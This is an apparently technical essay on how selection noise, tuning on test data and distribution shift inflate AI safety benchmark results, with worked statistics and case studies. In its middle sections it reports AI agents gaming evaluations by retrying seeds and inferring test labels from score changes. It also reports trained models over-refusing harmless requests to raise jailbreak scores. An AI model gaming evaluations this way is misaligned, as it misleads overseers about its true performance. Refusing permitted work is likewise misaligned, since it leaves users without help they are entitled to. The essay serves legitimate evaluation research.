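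The usual remedy is to give every method the same tuning budget. In the example with 200 prompts, 12 tries for each method would make both scores about 4 points too good, but the expected gap between them would be zero. The researchers would have to train 11 more baseline models, which can be expensive. Equal numbers of tries may also be unfair to a method with more hyperparameters, which needs more tries to find good settings. Researchers can compare the methods at several budgets to show whether the ranking depends on how much tuning each method gets.

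### A separate development set

The simplest way to remove the excess is to choose the settings on one set of prompts and score the winner on another. If the team in the running example tested its best model on 50 fresh prompts, a useless method would again have an expected score of 50%. Ordinary p-values and confidence intervals would be valid, no matter how many configurations the team had tried.

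Choosing settings on separate prompts has little downside when more prompts are available. If the team had only its original 50, it would have to split them, perhaps using 25 for choosing and 25 for the final score. The half-width of the final score's confidence interval would grow from about 14 points to about 20. The choice would also get worse. If the configurations' true win rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the one chosen on 50 prompts is on average 4.7 points better than a typical one, compared with only 3.6 points for the one chosen on 25.

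Hu and Tang tested this remedy by scoring the first and last versions of an instruction on 64 questions not used in the search. This removed the average bias in the estimated gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. They also split the selection questions during the search, choosing a rewrite on one half and accepting it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs, this didn't produce better instructions than accepting the highest scorer.

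Splitting a benchmark's prompts into a tuning set and a test set protects only against overfitting to particular prompts. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a method for repairing fine-tuned models without further training, uses about 60% of each benchmark's prompts to fit the repair and the other 40% for the headline scores. The paper notes that both parts come from the same benchmarks, so the scores don't show whether the repair works on other kinds of requests. The paper also reports that taking the harmless prompts for fitting from a different dataset could reverse some of the results.

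If benchmark designers made the split, as Beyer and colleagues propose, everyone would tune on the same small development set, which would make papers easier to compare. The main risk they see is that reviewers might start to accept results on the small set as sufficient, leaving researchers little reason to run the full test. They suggest that each benchmark's documentation state which claims each set can support, and that reviewers insist on the full set for important claims.

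If the full benchmark includes the development prompts, its score partly measures performance on prompts used for tuning. With 50 development prompts in a benchmark of 500, scoring 10 points too high on those 50 would raise the overall score by one point. Reporting the score on the other 450 separately would avoid this. Beyer and colleagues also recommend separate, predefined splits for safety training and testing, and suggest that benchmark designers regularly release new held-out prompts, perhaps every quarter.

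### Using every prompt for both jobs

Cross-fitting lets a team use every prompt for choosing and for scoring, but never for both in the same round. The team could divide its 50 prompts into five groups of ten. It would pick the best configuration on the first 40 prompts and score it on the remaining ten, then repeat with each of the other groups held out. Adding up the wins from the five held-out groups gives a score out of 50. If no configuration had any effect, the expected total would be 25.

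No further training is necessary, but the team may choose different models on different groups of prompts, so the score measures its way of choosing a model rather than any one model. The five results are also not independent, because the same prompts are used to choose a model in some rounds and to score one in another, so the usual confidence interval formulas don't strictly apply.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed a version of this called SIREN, with confidence intervals that account for the selection. After a search for good prompts or programs ends, SIREN splits a fresh pool of questions in half ten times, each time using one half to weight the surviving candidates and the other to score them. On mathematics questions with a random search, SIREN correctly identified whether tuning had beaten the default in 42 of 44 cases, compared with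 21 when reporting the highest score on the whole pool.

That comparison favors SIREN, because the correct answer was defined using SIREN's own weighting rule. Under that rule, with scores between 0 and 1 and the settings in the main experiments, a candidate that scores 0.1 higher gets only about 10% more weight, so the SIREN score is close to the average of all the surviving candidates. A team that plans to use only the best candidate needs a different measure.

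A team can also publish the results for every configuration. If the 12 win rates in the running example averaged 50%, a best score of 62% would look like luck, but an average of 58% would make the method look more promising, whichever configuration scored highest. Picking a winner doesn't affect the average, but the average still depends on the 50 shared prompts. With a correlation of 0.5 between configurations, its standard error is 5.2 points, not much less than the 7.1 points for a single score.

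Readers who have every model's result on every prompt can also estimate the excess directly. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues draw a random sample of prompts, smaller than the full set and with repeats allowed, and find the model that scores highest on it. They measure how far that model's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full set, average this difference over thousands of samples, and scale the result to the full number of prompts. The method accounts for correlation between models' scores because it uses all the models' results on each sampled prompt. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test with 500 tasks and 173 models, it lowers the top score of 79.2% by 0.9 points. The record on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

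This correction is mathematically guaranteed only for large test sets, so with 50 prompts it would give a rough estimate. It also works only if the team publishes every configuration it tried, including the failures.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

A test set is no longer fresh once researchers use its scores to plan their next experiment. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets researchers consult a held-out set many times while limiting how much they can learn about its particular prompts. Researchers submit a model to a program that has a development set and a held-out set. If the model's scores on the two sets are close, the program returns only the development score. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and uses up one unit of a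 fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops returning scores.

The budget limits how often the program reveals that a model has overfitted the development set. A team that never overfits can keep querying the holdout, because it learns little more than that the development and holdout scores agree. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative for confirming hypotheses before publication, notes that the number of overfitting cases a reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of its size.

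The protection comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single prompt can affect the answers. For Thresholdout, that limit is 2B/(σn), where B is the budget, σ is the amount of noise and n is the number of held-out prompts. Smaller values give stronger protection. With a budget of 10 and noise of about 2 percentage points, a limit of 0.1 requires 10,000 prompts. With only 50 prompts, the same budget and the same limit, the noise would have to be larger than the entire 0–100% scale.

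Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler scheme for machine learning competitions, in which teams submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder shows a new, rounded score only if an entry beats the team's previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. This prevents teams from using tiny changes in their scores to fit the held-out data. Blum and Hardt proved that the leaderboard stays accurate even when each entry depends on earlier feedback, and the scheme also worked well on real entries from a Kaggle competition.

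That accuracy also requires a lot of data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows with the inverse cube of the error it allows, so halving the error takes about eight times as many items. The test set must also grow in proportion to the number of accounts, because a participant with several accounts gets more feedback.

The Ladder wouldn't have fixed the problem in the running example. Suppose the team submitted its four ablation models to a Ladder with steps of 5 points, in order, with win rates of 54%, 62%, 50% and 58%. The leaderboard would show 55%, then 60%, and stay there. The Ladder slows the overfitting that comes from repeated feedback, but on a test of 50 prompts it can still show a score that is high by chance.

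Both schemes also need someone other than the researchers to hold the test prompts and run the scoring. Anyone can download the prompts in most public safety benchmarks, so a team can score as many configurations as it likes on its own computers.

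## How much do selected gains shrink on fresh tests?

Several research groups have tested a winning method or model on data not used to choose it. Some of the gains vanished, some shrank by half and some hardly changed. The share of a gain that remained depended on the size of the original test and on how much the new test differed from it.

### Two reasons for a drop

Suppose the team in the running example tests its winning model on several thousand new prompts from the same source as its original 50, and the model beats the baseline 55% of the time instead of 62%. The 7-point drop is due to selection noise, the luck that comes from reporting the best of 12 scores.

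The team then tries several thousand prompts of another kind, such as harmful requests that come late in a long conversation, and the win rate is 50%. The model really is better on the kind of prompt the team tuned for, but the improvement doesn't carry over. Such a change in the test data is called distribution shift.

A larger original test would have reduced the selection noise but not the shift. A retest on a different benchmark combines both effects, so a low score there could come from either.

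*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) has an example with little distribution shift. In five runs, coding agents used one part of a Quran recitation dataset to improve a program for that data, and the researchers then scored the programs on a held-out part. The scores measure error, so lower is better.

| Run | Score on the tuning data | Score on the held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, run 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 |
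| Claude, run 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 |
| Codex, run 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 |
| Claude, run 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 |
| Claude, run 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 |

Every program did worse on the held-out data. The program that had ranked first fell to second, and the one that had ranked third fell to last. Errors about when to abstain make up 0.5 of the last-place program's 0.588.

### An exam made of the baseline's mistakes

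The choice of test items can also inflate a gain. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict what short computer programs print. In each of three rounds, the latest model wrote new programs and tried to predict their output. Schröder collected the programs it got wrong at least once in four attempts, ran them to get the right answers, and trained the original model again on the whole collection. Schröder ran four parallel series with different seeds.

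The exam had 889 programs, all of which the original model had failed in four attempts. After the experiment, Schröder drew a fresh exam of 2,340 programs without looking at how the model did on them. The table shows the average gain in each round, in percentage points.

| Round | Gain on the original exam | Gain on the fresh exam | 95% interval for the fresh exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6 | 0.4 | −1.6 to 2.3 |
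| 2 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 to 7.9 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 1.1 to 5.0 |

The first round's gain almost disappeared on the fresh exam. Any further training changes some of a model's answers, for better or worse. On an exam made only of the original model's failures, nearly every change that affects the score has to be an improvement. The fresh exam also included programs that the original model had got right, and after one round the trained models got 37% of those wrong. They also solved 3.8% of the programs the original model had missed. Because it had missed far more programs than it had got right, these gains were just enough to cancel the losses.

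More of the gains survived in the later rounds, because these compare two trained models and neither had determined which programs were in the exam. The third round's gain still fell by half. Schröder had used the original exam to help design several earlier experiments, which may have inflated scores on it. The fresh exam also covered a wider range of programs, so distribution shift may explain some of the drop.

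A safety team would have the same problem if it built its test from prompts on which the baseline had given harmful answers. In an extreme case, suppose a baseline has a 20% chance of giving a harmful answer to each of 500 prompts. One pass through them produces about 100 harmful answers. If the team keeps those 100 prompts and runs the baseline on them again without further training, the model will give only about 20 harmful answers, and its unsafe rate will seem to have fallen from 100% to 20%. Scoring the baseline again would reveal this mistake, but it wouldn't have revealed Schröder's problem, because the original model's failures were stable. It still solved only 12 of the 889 programs when Schröder retested it.

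*The Frontier Must Grow* also reports a smaller test that failed to confirm a gain. Schröder trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a larger model's successful solutions to coding tasks, and registered the analysis for a confirmatory test on 46 tasks. The trained model solved an average of 23 tasks over three seeds, compared with 20 for the original model. When related tasks were grouped into families, the trained model did better on 18 families and worse on 12 (p = 0.18).

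The failure to replicate doesn't show that the training failed. The models differed on 30 families, and the trained model had to win at least 20 of them for the one-sided test to reach significance. Even if its true chance of winning each one were two in three, it would reach 20 only about 58% of the time. A test on 46 tasks gives weak evidence about a gain, whether or not the gain replicates.

### Ten searches for safety training methods

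The most direct evidence about safety training comes from Chen and colleagues' study, in which AI agents invented safety training methods. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again.

The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed:

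gap closed = (new score − baseline score) / (1 − baseline score)

A method that raises a score from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the results from the three to five benchmarks for each failure using a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n results. A method that made no progress on even one benchmark therefore scored zero overall.

The table gives the results for the winning methods. Prompt injection here means obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing, and reward hacking means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. The researchers also tried each method on a second, larger model, and the last column shows how many times larger that model was.

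| Alignment failure | Methods tried | Gap closed on the selecting benchmarks | What was new in the held-out benchmark | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | Choices in text adventure games | 2× |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | Different incentives to deceive | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | A model using tools as an agent | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks | 1.8× |
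| Social bias | 170 | 60% | Scenes with two people, new occupations | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | A different privacy law | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | Unseen games from the same benchmark | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | Checking summaries | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | Science questions | 2× |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | False assumptions, pushback over several turns | 2× |

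The counts come from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper. They add up to 1,660, although the text gives a total of 1,601.

On the held-out benchmarks, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. If training had made no difference, the chance of ten wins would be about 1 in 1,000. The paper shows the held-out scores only as bars without printed values, so readers can't calculate exactly how much each gain shrank.

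Selection noise can explain only part of the gains on the benchmarks used for selection. These benchmarks had about 200 test examples each on average. Suppose a failure has three such benchmarks, the untrained model scores 50% on each, and 150 methods have no effect. The best-scoring method would then close at most about 11% of the gap to a perfect score by chance. This figure would be higher if the untrained model scored closer to perfect, because the gap would be smaller. Even so, 11% is far below the 82% for deception, though it is a substantial fraction of the 26% for sycophancy.

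Anthropic, where the research took place, reports that several searches for a deception method closed 85% of the gap on average, so the 82% in the table was not an unusually lucky run. But that average uses the best score from each search, so it still includes some selection noise. The sycophancy results were less stable. When the researchers repeated a search with the same set-up, the best scores varied by more than the roughly 6-to-9-point differences between set-ups.

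The gains also held when the researchers applied the methods to larger models. This required new training runs, so a lucky seed in the original search can't explain the results.

### Does the winner beat the runner-up?

A method can be much better than no training without being better than the other methods in the search. Chen and colleagues checked this for two failures by running Petri, their simulated audit, on methods from different parts of the ranking. They ran 100 conversations per method and scored behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

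| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the winner scored slightly worse than the middle method. The 95% margins are about 0.6 points for each, so the winner's true score could be anywhere from 0.7 points better to 1.1 points worse. On prompt injection, the middle method had already achieved 6.2 of the winner's 6.6 points of improvement.

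Selection noise could produce this pattern if luck determined much of the order in the upper half. Chen and colleagues suggest other explanations. The benchmarks used for selection may stop measuring anything that matters in the audit once a method does well on them, or models this small may have little room left to improve. The returns may also continue, but too slowly to detect with four methods per failure.

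Another experiment shows how poorly the score used for selection can rank good methods. The researchers repeated two searches but let agents test only unusual ideas. For sycophancy, the new winner closed 34% of the gap on the benchmarks used for selection, compared with 23% for the ordinary search's winner. But it did worse in the audit and was barely safer than the untrained model. For power seeking, both winners closed 41% of the gap, but the new one was much safer in the audit.

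The audit is a fresh test only if nobody has used it to choose a method. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, tried more than 50 solutions and kept the one with the best Petri score. That solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is probably somewhat too high, because Sonnet 5 chose the solution by that same score.

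### Searching on a single benchmark

The main searches used several benchmarks per failure. When Chen and colleagues used only one, the gains mostly failed to carry over.

For jailbreaks, the researchers ran three teams of eight agents and gave each team a different benchmark to improve on. The typical agent's best method closed 69% of the gap in the HarmBench team, 24% in the JailbreakBench team and 79% in the StrongREJECT team. The researchers then tested each team's winner on three refusal benchmarks it had not used. For all three winners, the average change from the untrained model was within 3 percentage points of zero.

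The gains on HarmBench and StrongREJECT are too large for selection noise to explain, so the methods must have learned something specific to the benchmark. Refusing more was one way to raise the score. The methods the researchers rejected for making the model refuse too many harmless requests had closed 80% of the gap on HarmBench, compared with 29% for the methods they accepted. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

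Testing on only one fresh benchmark can still be misleading. In a search on one prompt injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It also closed 69% on InjecAgent, which tests models that use tools, but on two other benchmarks it closed only 2% and −12% (it made the model worse). A team that had used InjecAgent as its only held-out test would have concluded that the method worked in general.

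Gains seem to shrink less when the tasks used for selection are more varied. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), AI systems rewrote a research agent's code, and the researchers kept rewrites that did well on a mixed set of tasks. The resulting agent matched or beat a human-engineered agent on all four external benchmarks. Some of the largest gains were in weather forecasting, a type of problem that the selection tasks did not include.

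### From chat to mathematics, coding and production

In an earlier Anthropic study, a gain held up better under one change of task than under another. The study was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model is trained using only a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

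In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods to predict which chat answers people prefer, and scored 0.23. Nine AI agents then worked for a combined 800 hours and scored 0.97.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which the researchers acknowledge made their test set "essentially" a validation set. Some agents tried many seeds and kept the best. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in the score. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but unlimited feedback can inflate scores even without cheating.

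Wen and colleagues then tested two leading methods on new tasks. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the best human-tuned result. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied on the strong model's own untrained predictions, which were much less accurate for code. More chat data in the original test would not have prevented this failure.

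The researchers retuned hyperparameters for each new task but left the methods unchanged. If they used the final scores for tuning, the results on the new tasks may also be slightly too high.

In the last test, Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this was the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that scored 0.78 on chat, well below the winner's 0.97. If the full report is right, the production result is little evidence of how the 0.97 method would have done. Wen and colleagues also tried only one method, and they suspect their way of extracting the model's preferences was too crude. The test therefore didn't show that the gain carries over to production, but it doesn't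 rule that out.

Wen and colleagues also found that a fresh test may not expose a shortcut. On the mathematics task, one agent discovered that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could do well without using the weak teacher. Methods that exploited such patterns also did well on separate test data from harder or different sources, because that data contained the same patterns.

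### Why years of reuse did little harm to ImageNet

Image recognition researchers spent most of a decade comparing models on the same 50,000 labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built a new test set by following the original procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old photographs corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new ones.

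Selection noise can't explain a drop of that size. With 50,000 photographs and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 0.2 points, and even the luckiest of 1,000 equally good, independent models would score only about 0.6 points too high. Overfitting should also have hurt the newest models most, because researchers developed them after years of feedback from the same test. Those models instead lost the least. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. Accuracy no longer fell when they used only the photographs whose labels people agreed on most.

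Another 2019 paper, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs and colleagues, examined more than 100 machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout the competition, while a hidden part determines the final ranking. The two parts usually come from the same source, so comparing scores on them measures selection noise with little effect from distribution shift. Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

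Large test sets are one reason. In Hu and Tang's model, with 50 prompts and true win rates that varied by 5 points, only a third of the winner's lead over the average candidate was real. The table extends that calculation to larger tests, assuming true scores around 50% and independent noise. The columns differ in how much the true scores vary.

| Test size | Lead that survives if true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points | Lead that survives if it is 2 points |
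|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 7% |
| 100 | 50% | 14% |
| 300 | 75% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 94% |
| 50,000 | over 99% | 99% |

The other reason gains shrink less is that the entries are similar. Image models trained on the same data tend to get the same photographs right, so much of the luck is shared and doesn't affect the ranking. With 300 prompts and a standard deviation of 2 points in the candidates' true scores, 32% of the lead remains on a fresh test if the candidates' noise is uncorrelated, and 49% remains if the correlation is 0.5.

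Safety tests with 50 to 300 prompts are too small to give much protection against selecting gains that are due to chance. Similarity among the models compared may give some protection, especially when a team compares configurations of one method. Searching across very different methods gives less, but there may also be more real differences to detect.

The ImageNet result also depended on model rankings staying much the same under distribution shift. Models that did better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones, whereas the winners of the single-benchmark jailbreak searches were on average no safer on other benchmarks. A model can do well on a set of harmful requests by refusing almost everything, and ImageNet has no equally simple shortcut.

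A retest also has to be large enough to be informative. Suppose the running example's winner has a true win rate of 55%. A retest on 50 fresh prompts has no selection bias, but the winner will still score 50% or lower more than a quarter of the time, and it will score 62% or higher again about one time in five.

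## What does it mean when an ablation goes up and down?

In the running example's ablation, the win rate went from 54% to 62%, down to 50% and up again to 58% as the safety term got stronger. With 50 prompts behind each score, these results don't show that the second strength is the right one, as the team concluded. They also don't show that the method fails, as a sceptic might conclude from such erratic results.

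### How often noise produces a zigzag

If the strength made no difference, the four scores would be equally likely to come out in any of 24 orders (ignoring ties). Only one order rises at every step. Ten change direction twice, as the team's scores do, so noise alone would produce a zigzag 42% of the time.

Even a steady improvement would usually produce scores that go up and down. Suppose the true win rates are 50%, 54%, 58% and 62%. Each score has a standard error of about 7 points, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 9.9 points. With a true difference of 4 points, two neighbouring scores would come out in the right order 66% of the time. All four would do so only about 19% of the time, or 28% if the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 because they share prompts. To get all four independent scores in the right order 80% of the time, the team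 would need about 700 prompts per score.

The zigzag shows that the noise is as large as the differences the team is interpreting, but it doesn't refute the method. The highest and lowest scores are 12 points apart. If all four scores had the same true win rate, that gap would average 14.5 points if they were independent, or about 10 if they had a correlation of 0.5. The peak at the second strength is part of this noise too, and it is probably too high because it is the best of several scores.

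### Testing for a trend

Medical researchers have the same problem when they give groups of patients different doses of a drug. Instead of comparing doses two at a time, they can test for a trend across all of them. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual choice is the Cochran–Armitage test, which in effect fits a straight line to the rates and asks whether its slope differs from zero. With n prompts at every strength, the test statistic is:

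z = Σ tᵢxᵢ / √( n × p(1 − p) × Σ tᵢ² )

Here xᵢ is the number of wins at each strength, p is the overall win rate, and tᵢ is the position of each strength, numbered so that the positions add up to zero. For four equally spaced strengths, the positions are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The team's wins give:

(−1.5 × 27) + (−0.5 × 31) + (0.5 × 25) + (1.5 × 29) = 0

The line fitted to the scores is exactly flat. A curve with a single peak fits no better, because the two middle strengths and the two outer strengths both average 56%. The scores therefore support neither a steady rise nor a rise followed by a decline, the patterns one would expect from a working safety term.

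The scores don't rule these patterns out either. The slope has a standard error of 3.1 points per step, so its 95% interval runs from about −6 to +6, which allows for a rise of as much as 18 points between the weakest and strongest settings. If the true rise were 4 points per step, the test would detect it only 25% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 240 prompts per score, about a third of the number needed to get the scores in the right order.

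The Jonckheere–Terpstra test compares every answer at a stronger setting with every answer at a weaker one and counts how often the stronger setting does better. It suits graded scores, such as a harm rating from 1 to 10. When answers are scored only as wins or losses and each setting has the same number of prompts, it also shows no trend here. Both tests assume a separate group of prompts for each strength, as in a dose trial where each patient gets one dose. When all the models answer the same prompts, a team can calculate a slope for each prompt and test whether the average slope differs from zero.

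A trend test can also detect a clear trend when results zigzag. For example, over-refusal fell unevenly as Li and colleagues added examples meant to prevent it. If they measured their rates on their 500 harmless validation prompts, the counts were 25, 12, 21, 10 and 8 refusals. The Cochran–Armitage test gives z = −2.97 and p = 0.003, so the decline is probably real. The rise from 12 to 21 refusals could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

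### When the peak is real

Some curves really do rise and then fall, and one cause is too much training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, the general misalignment that training on a narrow task can cause. They trained two versions of each of 12 open models, one on insecure code and one on secure code for comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each model's completions of 240 sentences from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The gap between the two versions' scores measures the emergent misalignment.

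They saved a checkpoint about every five steps and looked for the last "safe" one, after which the gap was statistically significant. On average, models that became misaligned had already learned 93% of the coding task by then. A score that combined skill and alignment would therefore rise and then fall. The table shows the gap at the end of training and the last safe step out of 40 for two seeds.

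| Model | Gap, seed 100 | Gap, seed 200 | Last safe step, seed 100 | Last safe step, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) | 24 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) | End | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) | End | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) | End | 32 |

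For DeepSeek-V3.1, the gaps are large and both seeds give the same stopping point, so noise is an unlikely explanation. The exact stopping point is less certain for other models. For Qwen3-235B, stopping at step 24 would have worked for the first seed but been too late for the second, which was already significantly misaligned after step 12.

Which steps count as "safe" also depends on the size of the test. With fewer test sentences, fewer gaps would be significant, and the last step counted as safe would come later even though the models were no safer. A developer could avoid this by setting the largest acceptable gap in advance and stopping while the whole confidence interval is still below it.

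A trade-off between refusal and helpfulness can also produce a peak. As the safety term gets stronger, a model gives fewer harmful answers but may also refuse more harmless requests. If the judge scores both, the win rate will rise until the extra refusals lower it more than the safety gains raise it. In that case, measuring the two rates separately should show harmful answers falling steadily and refusals of harmless requests rising steadily.

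A third possible cause is that the settings interact. A strong safety term may need a lower learning rate than a weak one, so testing all the strengths at one learning rate will favour whichever strength suits that rate. The team in the running example ran its ablation at the winning configuration's learning rate, which favours the second strength.

### Three ablations in one safety paper

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to keep a model safe when a customer fine-tunes it on data that includes harmful examples. At each training step, the method compares the update from the customer's data with one from a small set of safety examples, and removes the part of the first that conflicts with the second. The harmful score is the percentage of unsafe answers to 1,000 harmful prompts. Accuracy is the percentage of 872 film reviews that the model correctly classifies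 as positive or negative, which is the customer's task.

| Safety examples | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 4.6% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy | 93.81% | 94.04% | 93.92% | 93.58% | 93.69% |

The paper gives no intervals for these scores, and the differences are too small to show that 20 examples is the best number or that more do harm. The rise from 3.5% to 3.9% is only four more unsafe answers. Even if all 35 earlier failures recurred, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.125. A trend test on the five harmful scores gives a p-value of 0.61. The difference in accuracy between 20 and 100 examples is four film reviews.

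Yi and colleagues conclude that 20 examples are enough and that adding more brings no significant benefit. They don't claim that 20 is the best number. The data support their conclusion fairly well, because even at the upper end of the 95% interval, 20 examples are only about 1.3 points worse than 200, compared with a harmful score of 51% without any defence. A flat curve measured this precisely is useful evidence that the exact setting doesn't matter much.

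They also varied the weight of the safety update from 0.5 to 100 and found what they call a "clear trade-off". The harmful score fell from 4.4% to a low of 3.4%, a difference of ten unsafe answers, while accuracy fell from 93.92% to 92.78%, a difference of ten film reviews. If one treats the scores as separate samples, the p-values are 0.25 and 0.34, so these two differences alone don't establish a trade-off. It is plausible, though, and since accuracy declined gradually as the weight increased, a trend test on all six weights might detect it.

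Another ablation in the paper shows an interaction between the training loss and the number of safety examples that noise can't explain. The researchers compared ordinary training on refusals with a loss that keeps the model's word probabilities close to those of the original model. With ten safety examples, the harmful score was 31.5% for ordinary training and 4.6% for the other loss, a difference of about 17 standard errors. Ordinary training needed at least 100 examples to reach comparable safety. A team that tested only with 200 examples could have concluded that the choice of loss hardly matters.

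### How to tell a real optimum from noise

The team in the running example already has some useful data, because it trained every strength at three learning rates. If the strength made no difference, the second strength would do best at both of the other learning rates only one time in 16, so that result would be modest evidence for a real peak.

New training runs with different seeds would show whether the peak persists. Testing strengths between the existing ones would also help, because a real peak usually has good scores on both sides. The true curve could be jagged, since training can be unstable. In that case, a small change in the set-up might move the peak, and the team's advice to use the second strength would be of little use to others.

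Drug developers do this in two stages. Phase II trials explore several doses, and phase III trials test the chosen dose on new patients. One method for the exploratory stage is MCP-Mod, which stands for multiple comparison procedure and modelling. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion of MCP-Mod as an efficient statistical methodology* (2014) describes how it works:

1. Before the trial, the researchers choose a set of plausible dose-response shapes, such as a steady rise, an early plateau or a hump. The drug companies' rule of thumb is three to seven shapes and four to seven active doses, with the highest dose more than ten times the lowest.
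2. After the trial, they test the data against each shape, with a correction for making several tests.
3. If at least one test is significant, they fit the best model or models to all the data and use the curve to estimate the right dose.

In the running example, a team that had specified a steady rise, a plateau from the second strength onwards and a hump in the middle would have got z-scores of 0, 0.3 and 0. Because the largest would have needed to be about 2, the analysis would have stopped there without naming a best strength.

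The team also never trained a model with the safety term switched off and everything else the same, which would have served as the placebo group that MCP-Mod requires. Without that model, the ablation can't separate the effect of the safety term from that of the rest of the training.

The European Medicines Agency warns that picking the dose with the most impressive result against placebo leads to biased estimates, because of "random highs". In simulations, the dose-finding method MCP-Mod controlled this bias and performed more consistently than methods that compare doses in pairs. The FDA (2016) also endorsed MCP-Mod and linked poor dose-finding to failed phase III trials, but noted that simulation results depend on the models used in them.

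It takes fewer patients to show that a drug works at some dose than to find the best dose, and the European regulator notes that sample sizes chosen for the first purpose are usually unsuitable for the second. The same is true of prompts. To confirm that the second strength beats the baseline, the team could retrain that configuration and test it on about 200 fresh prompts, which would give 80% power if the true win rate is 60%. Showing that a strength with a true win rate of 62% is better than one with 58% would take about 2,350 prompts per model, or roughly half that if the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5. The team may reasonably decide that it doesn't need to know which strength is best.

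### Significant with the component, not significant without it

Suppose a paper tests a method on 200 prompts and reports a win rate of 59% (p = 0.01), which falls to 54% (p = 0.29) when one component is removed. The paper concludes that the component is essential, because the method works only with it.

Each p-value compares one version with the baseline, so neither tests the difference between the two versions. The versions differ by 5 points with a standard error of about 5, which gives a p-value of 0.31. The 95% interval for the component's effect runs from 5 points worse to 15 points better.

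Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern described this error in a 2006 paper whose title states that the difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant. The error can also occur when the two p-values are far apart. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, gives the example of two identical experiments with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which correspond to z-scores of 1.28 and 2.81. The difference between the z-scores has a standard error of √2, so the results are only 1.1 standard errors apart.

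The error is common in other fields. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011) found 157 articles where the error was possible, and 79 of them contained it. In about a third of the 79, the missing comparison would clearly have been significant anyway. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found the error just as common in neuroscience a decade later.

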